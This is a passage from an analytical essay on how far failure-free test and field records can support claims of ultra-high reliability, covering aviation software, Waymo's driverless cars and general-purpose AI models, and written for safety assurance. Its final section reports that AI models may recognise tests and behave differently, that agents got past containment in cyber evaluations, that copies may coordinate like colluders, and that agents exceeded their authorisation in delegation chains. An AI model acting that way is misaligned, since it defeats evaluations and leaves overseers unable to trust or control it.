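The accident record gives a rough upper bound on the failure rate. Daniels and Tudor cite a Boeing count of 27,012 commercial jets in service. At 3,000 hours each per year, the fleet would fly about 80 million hours annually. The fleet was smaller in earlier years and many aircraft carried older software, so a billion hours is a reasonable guess for the whole period. With no accidents of this kind, the 95% upper bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for all the software on an aircraft together. Divided among the hundred catastrophic failure conditions in the British allocation, this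 bound averages 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per condition, well inside the limit.

No test before service could have supported such a figure. But the figure is an average over many types of aircraft, and a type with few hours barely affects it. If one type accounted for 10 million of those hours and its software caused a crash once in 10 million hours on average, which is the British limit for all of an aircraft's systems combined, there would still be a 37% chance of no crash so far. The record reflects backups, pilots and repairs as well as the code, and it can't show how much DO-178B contributed.

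Nuclear protection systems have a much smaller record because they are rarely needed. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors had needed its protection system once a year for 30 years, there would have been about 13,000 demands. Even if every demand had succeeded and all the reactors had used the same design, this record would support a claimed failure probability of only 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per demand. The 30 demands at a single reactor would support a claim of only 10%.

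### Correct code, wrong requirements

The aviation record looks worse once it includes accidents in which the software met its specification. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds and slid on a film of water for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available. It overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software blocked reverse thrust unless both main landing gears were under compression, a condition meant to show that the aircraft was on the ground. The National Research Council points out that the program met its specification flawlessly. It would also have passed all three coverage tests described above. The designers needed to block reverse thrust only in the air, but they had assumed that an uncompressed gear always means an airborne aircraft.

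Daniels and Tudor add three accidents. At São Paulo in 2007, the pilot of an A320 with one unusable thrust reverser pulled back only one thrust lever after landing, but the software required both levers to be at idle or in reverse. The other two are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS followed its requirements and pushed the nose down after an angle-of-attack sensor failed. The A330 upset of 2008 is similar, since its computers followed a faulty rule for handling false readings.

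Software was only one factor in some of these accidents, and the A320 entered service four years before DO-178B appeared. Counting all four accidents anyway gives a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour over about a billion hours, with a 95% upper bound of about 9 × 10⁻⁹. That is far below the British allocation of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all of an aircraft's systems, although the list of accidents may not be complete.

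The 737 MAX's record is very different when taken alone. When regulators grounded it, airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft and had been flying them for less than two years. Even if 400 aircraft had each flown 3,000 hours a year for two full years, the total would be 2.4 million hours. Two crashes in that time give a rate of at least 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 800 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

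Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use the 737 MAX as an example of a carefully checked safety claim that was badly wrong. They argue that an assessment should explicitly allow for this possibility, using arithmetic like that of Ord and colleagues for flawed arguments. If a regulator is 99% confident that the probability of an accident is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight, and certain that it is at most 10⁻³ even if that claim is wrong, the worst-case average is about 10⁻⁵ per flight, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. Accident-free flights reduce the worst case slowly. An assessor who is initially 80% confident in a limit of 10⁻⁵ needs about 1,000 of them to justify an average of 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much, to give the doubt a factual basis.

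### Finding faults before they kill

Airliners have another protection, which pre-service tests don't measure. Operators report incidents as well as accidents, investigators look for the cause, and the FAA can issue an Airworthiness Directive that requires airlines to correct the fault or work around it. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise Bishop's statistical model of this process. In the model, under plausible assumptions, repairs make a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if aircraft keep flying after someone discovers a fault and some repairs don't work.

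Suppose a program has ten faults, one failure in a hundred leads to a crash, and developers remove each fault after its first failure. The fleet can then have at most ten failures and 0.1 expected crashes over its life, however often the faults would recur if left in place. Over the 9 × 10⁷ hours of the thousand-aircraft fleet, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour. Without repairs, ten faults that each caused a failure once in a million hours would produce 900 failures and nine crashes. If only half of all repairs worked, each fault would cause two failures on average and the expected crashes would rise to 0.2. Delays in repair matter more, because each year the fleet flies with one of these faults adds three failures on average.

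A fleet can come close to the aviation target even if its software falls far short of it, provided that most failures are survivable and that someone recognises them as warnings. The A330 upset met both conditions, and Airbus changed the faulty rule afterwards. There was also a warning before the first 737 MAX crash. The previous day, another crew had landed the same aircraft safely after the same malfunction, but the aircraft went back into service. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX after that crash, and a second one crashed less than five months later.

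The system worked faster in a late 2025 recall. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots, and several people needed hospital treatment. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Regulators ordered airlines to fix about 6,000 affected aircraft before returning them to normal service. The reported trigger was physical, so the problem was neither a simple coding mistake nor a wrong rule about how to fly.

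The remedy for most of the aircraft was to return to an earlier version of the software. Software changes can therefore reduce safety as well as improve it. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems stop improving after a long history of repairs, because the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Neural networks don't fit DO-178C, because developers can't trace what a network has learned back to individual requirements. As of December 2026, the standard meant to fill this gap is unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the committee's seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the publication target, after a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the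 end of December 2026.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) sorts AI by how much it does without a person, not by how bad a failure would be. Its four levels run from background analysis at level 0 to automation with little or no human intervention at level 3.

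The guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay, reports that under this guidance an AI system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, except where a failure could be catastrophic. It also reports that EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the uncertainty within bounds.

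The US FAA's 2024 AI roadmap calls for an incremental approach and distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterward. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

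The SAE and EUROCAE draft sets the clearest limit on criticality. Its first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C, where the worst outcome is a major failure condition. Developers can't use it for functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee attributes this restriction to the novelty of the technology, but the limit is also close to the point where testing stops being practical. The FAA's limit for a major condition is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which a thousand simulated copies could demonstrate at 95% confidence in under two weeks. For a hazardous condition, the limit is 10⁻⁷, and the same test would take more than three years.

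## Can miles driven show that self-driving cars are safe enough?

Aviation's draft standard keeps neural networks out of functions that could cause a crash, but similar technology already drives driverless taxis. Self-driving cars can start from a much easier standard than flight computers, because the human drivers they replace kill people fairly often. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

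### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

The zero-failure formula gives the basic answer. At 95% confidence, the cars need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so the same calculation for injuries requires only 3.9 million miles.

Measuring the death rate or showing an improvement takes much more driving. In their RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which human drivers would have about 96 deaths. If the cars really are 20% safer than people, a tester needs about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that they are safer at all. Over that distance, the cars would have about 96 deaths and human drivers about 120, and the tester has to detect that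 difference. By the same method, showing a 5% improvement would take about 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

A large improvement is easier to detect. Cars five times safer than human drivers would have an 87% chance of causing at most two deaths in 580 million miles, and that record would be enough to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

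### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo has the largest public record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in July.

However, Waymos were involved in two fatal crashes over those miles. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another driver then ran over the motorcyclist, according to Boing Boing (2025). A third death falls outside the period and the five areas. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into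 a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Kalra and Paddock's human rate counts deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts its vehicles involved in fatal crashes. One death can involve several vehicles, so the two are not quite comparable. A better benchmark comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in four of Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

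The table applies the few-failure bound to Waymo's record. The expected numbers for injuries come from Waymo's own benchmarks, and the number for deaths comes from the Institute's count:

| Worst outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate, relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 20% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 13% |
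| Death | at least 2 | about 6 | 105% |

The evidence is strong for injuries. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, so the count of three serious crashes may rise. But even ten serious crashes would leave the upper limit on Waymo's rate below 30% of the human rate.

For deaths, the record falls just short of showing that Waymo's cars are no worse than human drivers. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer fatal crashes over this distance. Each further death, whoever causes it, adds about 66 million miles to the distance needed. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

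The blog post *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* repeats an estimate that Waymo's cars are at least 3.2 times less likely than humans to have a fatal crash. Even 271.3 million miles without a death would support a factor of only two against the Institute's benchmark, so the estimate must depend on something besides the number of deaths.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, but injury data can't replace the missing evidence about deaths, because the predicted number of deaths depends on which injuries the forecaster starts from. If fatal crashes had fallen by 95%, as serious crashes have, Waymo's expected number would be about 0.3, and the chance of two or more would be 4%. If they had fallen by 82%, as injury crashes have, the expected number would be about one, and two would not be surprising.

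### Is the comparison fair?

Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts by their driverless cars. The federal threshold is now closer to the one for police reports. But people often don't report real crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward to account for them. Teoh and colleagues instead read the company's description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 incidents involving all companies' automated cars, 159 met this standard or might have, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

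Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. Waymo's own figure for the reduction in injury crashes, over a much longer distance, is 82%. The two methods agree closely, and outsiders applied one of them, so a choice about reporting is unlikely to explain the result. Waymo's researchers had also found large reductions in a peer-reviewed 2025 comparison over 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

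Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the Institute's sample, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates this effect using crashes from every American operator. Of the driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, against 66% of human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. But Waymo points out that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and crashes that inflated an airbag in any vehicle are also 82% less common for Waymo than for human drivers.

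The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Comparing Waymo with that average is reasonable for predicting what happens when its cars replace ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rates are unknown. If they had serious and fatal crashes at half the average rate, the upper limit on Waymo's rate of serious crashes would still be only 27% of theirs. But they would be involved in about three fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, so Waymo's two would be very weak evidence that its cars are safer.

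The age of the human-driven cars is a smaller complication. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than against drivers of recent models.

All these results are for Waymo. Most other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate reliable crash rates for them. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argues that the whole question is still open. That is true for deaths and for other companies, but the evidence on injuries in Waymo's established areas is too strong to call inconclusive.

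### Whose fault?

Waymo's statistics include crashes that other people caused. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes from 2025 and found that Waymo was most clearly at fault in one where a front wheel came off, a failure unrelated to the driving software.

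According to published accounts, Waymo's driving did not start any of the three fatal crashes. If they are excluded for that reason, the human benchmark must also exclude fatal crashes that someone other than the driver caused. Counting zero deaths for Waymo gives an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the original benchmark. But if drivers are mainly responsible for half of the fatal crashes they are involved in, the benchmark also falls to 1.1, and Waymo's record again only just reaches the human level.

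A car can also fail without being legally at fault, for example by braking so sharply that another car hits it. There is no sign of this in the Institute's data, where other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, although the sample is too small to be sure of any reduction.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers may miss some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison excludes freeways. It also excludes any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data leave out such crashes for human-driven cars.

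### New software and new cities

A test record applies only to an unchanged system, but Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware versions because separating them would leave too few crashes for each version. In July 2026, Waymo was also adapting its sixth-generation system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

Suppose the company counted only the latest quarter's 50 million miles. Human drivers would have about 11 serious crashes over that distance, so a quarter is long enough to show whether a release is far better than people at avoiding serious injuries. But human drivers would be involved in only about one fatal crash, so a release as deadly as they are would have a one in three chance of finishing the quarter without a fatal crash.

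An assessor can use evidence about an old version to assess a new one by adding up the doubts. If the assessor is 95% confident that the old version meets a limit and 99% confident that the new one is no worse, confidence that the new version meets it is at least 94%. After twenty updates that each add 1% doubt, that minimum falls to 75%. New mileage between updates can restore confidence about injuries, but it accumulates too slowly to do the same for deaths.

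The 99% has to come from other evidence, such as tests of both versions in the same simulated situations. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, describes how its author and colleagues revisited Kalra and Paddock's question for a developer who already has some confidence in the car before it drives. They later extended the method to a change in the car or its use, but the author reports that strong claims remain hard to prove.

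Moving to a new city raises the same problem. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have a 15% chance of having none. Early results can also make self-driving cars look more dangerous than they are. In the Institute's data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on just two crashes. After 21 million miles there, Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 84% below its human benchmark.

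Insurers handle small local records with credibility weighting, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies the idea to self-driving cars that move into new conditions. In its usual form, the estimated crash rate for the new city is

Z × (local rate) + (1 − Z) × (rate elsewhere), where Z = m / (m + k).

Here m is the number of local miles, and k is the number of local miles the record elsewhere is considered to be worth. If Waymo's record in the other four areas is worth 20 million Atlanta miles, Atlanta's own record gets 30% of the weight. The result depends on k, which measures how similar the cities are for driving.

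There is some evidence that Waymo's injury risk is similar from place to place. Its injury crash rate varies by a factor of only 1.7 across its five areas, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate varies by a factor of 3.4. But none of the five gets much snow. Denver does, and in July 2026 Waymo was preparing to run cars without a driver there. No number of miles in Phoenix can show how the cars will handle an icy hill, so k should be close to zero for that purpose.

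### How safe is safe enough?

If matching human drivers is the goal, road evidence may soon be sufficient even for deaths. Stricter goals quickly put it out of reach. The table gives the death-free distance needed for 95% confidence, starting from Kalra and Paddock's human rate, and how long Waymo would take at its pace in the first half of 2026, about 200 million miles a year:

| Target | Deaths per hour at 30 mph | Miles without a death | Time at Waymo's 2026 pace |
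|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 275 million | 1.4 years |
| 10 times safer | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.75 billion | 14 years |
| 100 times safer | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 27.5 billion | 140 years |
| 1,000 times safer | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 275 billion | 1,400 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand the safety levels in the last two rows, which are close to the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Cars have one advantage over aircraft because people drive so many miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If self-driving cars did all of that driving, they would complete 275 billion miles in about a month, but everyone would already depend on them by then.

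The strictest targets also need a different definition of failure. A stationary car can't avoid every speeding driver behind it, so a self-driving car that shares the road with human drivers is unlikely to have a thousand times fewer fatal crashes than they do. A target that strict makes sense only if it is limited to deaths the car causes, and investigators would have to decide which deaths those are.

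There is a good case for accepting a lower target at first. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument concerns total deaths, and the public may not judge self-driving cars that way. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down programs. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a crash rate below the human one doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

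Before deployment, Waymo uses a safety case and a set of acceptance criteria, rather than the comparison, to decide whether a new release is safe enough. It later uses the road record to check that process. This is sensible, but the road record is still a weak check where deaths are concerned.

### A heavy tail of surprises

Koopman argued in 2018 that developers may not be able to reach the stricter targets by driving to find dangerous situations and fixing each one. He reasoned that the world may contain a heavy tail of surprises, meaning a huge number of situations that are each extremely rare but together cause a substantial share of the danger.

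Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles on average. In one world there are ten kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles. In another there are 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. The developers drive 271 million miles and permanently fix each kind the first time it appears:

| | Ten kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected appearances of each kind | 27 | 0.0027 |
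| Share of kinds fixed | almost 100% | 0.27% |
| Miles between surprises afterwards | practically unlimited | about 1 million |

At the start, someone who only counts surprises can't distinguish the two worlds. In the second world, the developers have fixed about 270 problems, but the car is hardly any safer.

Real surprises partly overlap. A car that learns to avoid a fallen ladder may also avoid a fallen bicycle, so one fix can cover many kinds of surprise. Most surprises don't kill anyone, and a car, unlike an aircraft, can often slow down or stop when it is uncertain. Waymo's cars can also request remote help from a person. Waymo's low injury rate suggests that these defences work well in the situations its cars have met so far.

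The distribution of rare surprises that could cause deaths is still unknown. A kind of surprise that occurs once in a billion miles had only a 24% chance of appearing in Waymo's 271 million miles. Koopman concluded that a car must be able to recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe in it. Developers can test this by withholding whole categories of hazard from training, but they can only withhold hazards that somebody has already thought of.

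## What can tests show about rare catastrophic failures of general-purpose AI models?

A self-driving car does one job, and human drivers provide a standard for judging it. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks as agents. They handle so many requests that even a tiny failure rate soon produces many failures. The conditions that make a failure-free test record meaningful are also harder to meet for these models than for cars or flight computers.

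### Billions of requests a day

OpenAI confirmed in July 2025 that ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to TechRound. The number is probably higher now, since OpenAI's products reach more than a billion people a week, as its finance chief reports (Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*). Even at the 2025 volume, the zero-failure formula gives:

| Catastrophic failures per request | Failures in ChatGPT's traffic | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Time ChatGPT takes to handle as many requests |
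|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,500 a day | 3 million | under 2 minutes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 a day | 3 billion | 29 hours |
| 10⁻¹² | one in 400 days | 3 trillion | 3.3 years |

A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per use looks like the aviation standard, but at 2.5 billion uses a day it would mean about 900 catastrophes a year. A million representative tests without a failure would support an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which still allows 7,500 catastrophes a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that use on this scale can make improbable events eventually certain.

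The number of tests needed is less of an obstacle than in aviation, because developers can run many requests at once. If each request costs one cent, three billion tests would cost $30 million, which a large AI company could afford. Three trillion would cost $30 billion. But the formula is valid only if the tester knows what to count as a failure and the tests resemble real use.

### Which failures count?

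Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the field's main problems. They would count wrong answers, unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures, and even a correct answer if it rests on invalid reasoning. If a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the question to a person, they count that as a success. They also note that incident reports rarely record how much a system was used, so nobody can convert the number of incidents into a rate.

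Test results depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts, then multiplied the failure rates by the expected number of requests to estimate the number of failures. The measured gap between models depended on whether failing to refuse, or replying with gibberish, counted as a failure.

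The word "catastrophic" has no fixed meaning. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses it for errors that an AI judge scores above a certain point on a severity scale, and finds between about 3,000 and 63,000 of them per million queries, depending on the model. If those queries were typical of ChatGPT's traffic, even the lowest rate would mean 7.5 million such errors a day, so they are clearly not catastrophic in the sense used in aviation.

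A model's response rarely causes a disaster unless someone acts on it. For example, instructions for making a weapon cause deaths only if someone follows them. Testers can count dangerous responses, most of which may lead to no harm, but they can't count the deaths that would result. An aircraft system can also fail without causing a crash, but engineers understand much better how such failures lead to crashes.

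### What should the target be?

Bloomfield and Rushby's tentative figure of 10⁻¹² for existential risks is one starting point. They say the right value depends on how many systems are in use, how people use them and what harm they could do.

How strict the limit is also depends on its unit. With continuous operation, 10⁻¹² per hour means one failure in 114 million years for a single system, but one in 114 years for a million copies. A limit of 10⁻¹² per ChatGPT request would allow a failure every 400 days, an unacceptable rate for an event that could end human life.

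A limit on the total risk per year avoids this problem because it doesn't loosen as use grows. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed something close to this. According to Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, he argues that developers should have to prove that the risk of losing control of a system is below a strict limit. He notes that society accepts a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown, and suggests that it might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction from AI. Some chief executives put the risk at closer to one in ten, which is ten million times higher. If Russell's figure is also annual, ChatGPT's roughly 900 billion requests a year could carry an average risk of no more than about 10⁻²⁰ each, even if no other AI system added to the risk.

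*Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects risk limits from other industries to make a similar case. The target for American bridges, for example, is about three failures per million bridge-years. The post argues that many people are comfortable with probabilities of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives.

Some proposals for regulating AI assume much higher risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies develop AI at full speed for 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. These numbers are judgements made for a worked example, not measurements. But if they are even roughly right, a regulator would first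 need to remove large risks, and the difference between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹² would hardly matter yet.

AI companies mostly don't set limits of this kind. Many define capability thresholds, meaning abilities that would make a model too dangerous without further protection. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider it more principled to state directly how much risk is too much, for instance by limiting how far a model may raise the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). However, it is easier to test whether a model has a capability than to estimate the probability that somebody will use it to do harm.

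Companies also increasingly assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the baseline may be human performance, a competitor's model or the company's own previous model, and warns that total risk can grow unnoticed as the baseline moves. If a company allows each release to be up to 10% riskier than the last, 24 releases can multiply the risk almost tenfold without any of them exceeding that limit.

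Engineering calculations cannot settle the reliability target, because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls this a social and political question and notes that people tolerate deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft.

### Users and attackers choose the inputs

A manufacturer can base its tests of a flight computer on recorded flights. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a general-purpose model typically doesn't know where others will use it or which safeguards they will put around it. The operational profile also shifts as people discover new uses. Friar reports that in OpenAI's study of people with individual ChatGPT plans, users had tried roughly twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up as in their first month.

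Developers could replay the requests that users sent to an earlier model, which would give a fair sample of everyday conversations. This works less well for agents, because what an agent encounters next depends on what it has just done. If a new model takes a different first step, the recording soon stops matching the situations that model would face.

Attackers are a bigger problem, because they look for the rare inputs that a random sample would miss. Suppose a certain wording triggers a catastrophic response, and ordinary users enter it by chance once in a trillion requests. If a hundred people learn of it and each use it once a week, the failure rate rises nearly 6,000-fold, to 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ per request, although the model hasn't changed. Developers can hire people to attack a model before release, but if those people find no such wording, that doesn't show how long a larger and more determined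 group would need to find one.

Judging the results is also difficult. Nobody can read three billion responses, so the test oracle would have to be automatic. If it raised a false alarm on one response in 10,000, people would have 300,000 to check. Some harm appears only long after the test, for example when someone exploits a weakness in software that an agent wrote.

### When a model recognises a test

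A flight computer's program runs in the same way in a good simulator as in the air. An AI model may behave differently if something in its input suggests that it is being tested. If it always behaves well in tests that it recognises, those tests provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. For a model that recognises a share d of n failure-free tests, the 95% bound becomes

3 / [(1 − d) × n].

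If a model recognises 99% of a million tests as tests, the bound on its failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Even this bound may be too optimistic. A convincing opportunity to cause a catastrophe is hard to fake, so the tests the model fails to recognise may be mostly routine ones in which little could go wrong.

Tests can also differ from real use because the testers have changed the system. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment or affected real systems while ordinary safeguards were reduced or switched off. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but they don't measure how often the public version would do it.

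### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model share its faults, and agents that interact can coordinate in ways that resemble collusion, as Pan and colleagues note. Testing one agent at a time would never reveal a catastrophe that required a thousand agents to act together. A tester would have to run groups of a thousand, and each group run would count as a single test. Supporting a bound of 10⁻⁶ on the probability of catastrophe per group would take three million group runs, or three billion runs of individual agents.

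Experiments have found that agents based on the same model strongly tend to fail together. In some systems where agents delegated work down a hierarchy, longer chains of delegation led agents to exceed their authorisation more often, even when the group completed more of its tasks.

An average failure rate does not show this clustering. At 10⁻⁹ per request, ChatGPT's traffic would produce an average of 2.5 independent failures a day. The same average could come from 2,500 failures on one day in a thousand and none on the rest. A month-long trial would have only a 3% chance of including the bad day, and 2,500 simultaneous failures could do much more damage than the same number spread over the thousand days.

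### Many attempts at a long task

Some catastrophes would require an agent to complete a long series of steps, which can make testing easier. Developers often divide a dangerous task, such as an agent acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure, into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what can be inferred if the agent fails every time.

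Let p be the chance of passing any one milestone, k the number of milestones and B the number of attempts the agent makes in real use, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If p is small and every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance that it ever completes the task is about

B × pᵏ.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the chance is about

(Bp)ᵏ / k!,

which is much higher when B is large. Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, this record supports a chance of success below 1% over 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but over only 10 attempts if the agent keeps it.

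For a million attempts, the method requires 92 failed tests at each milestone in the first case and more than a million in the second. A modest number of tests can therefore rule out success at a task with several difficult steps, provided that a failure sends the agent back to the beginning. An agent that keeps notes, or shares them with other copies of itself, may not have to start again.

The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Suppose a hidden condition, such as a weakness shared by every target, holds in 1% of cases and makes every attempt succeed. Tests in separate, fresh environments would show a 1% success rate at each milestone. For a task with two milestones and one attempt at each, treating the milestones as independent would give a success rate of 0.01%, but the true rate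 is 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests don't check this assumption.

### New models and events without precedent

Test evidence also goes out of date quickly. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its model, instructions, tools or workflow change. If one unchanged model handled all of ChatGPT's traffic for two months without a catastrophic failure, those 150 billion requests would support an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the probability of such a failure per request, assuming all the other conditions held. To support a bound of 10⁻¹², the same model would have to run without a catastrophic failure for 3.3 years, far longer than developers now usually wait before releasing a better one.

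Collecting this evidence would also expose the public to the risk. Airlines and regulators can learn from crashes because flying continues after each one. Some AI catastrophes could happen only once, so there would be no earlier cases to learn from. Databases of past AI incidents are of limited help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that many rely on voluntary reports, which favour incidents that attract attention, and that the databases can't represent events that haven't happened yet.

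The absence of a global AI catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and by the zero-failure formula, four years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual chance of catastrophe as high as 53%. The record is even weaker evidence about human extinction, because anyone able to examine it will find that extinction hasn't happened.

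Staged deployment doesn't solve this problem either. The aircraft example allowed up to a 5% chance of a failure over all the stages, which would be intolerable for an existential catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby note that strategies based on recovering from failures don't directly apply when the harm is irreversible, though the same techniques could help detect near misses.

A claim that a model has ultra-high reliability needs more support than passed tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for advanced AI that rest on the developer's failure to find problems at the time of release. It argues that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for their safety.

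### What testing can show

Tests are much better at refuting a safety claim than at establishing one. *ERRORQUAKE* found severe errors in about 0.3% of answers from the best models and 6.3% from the worst.

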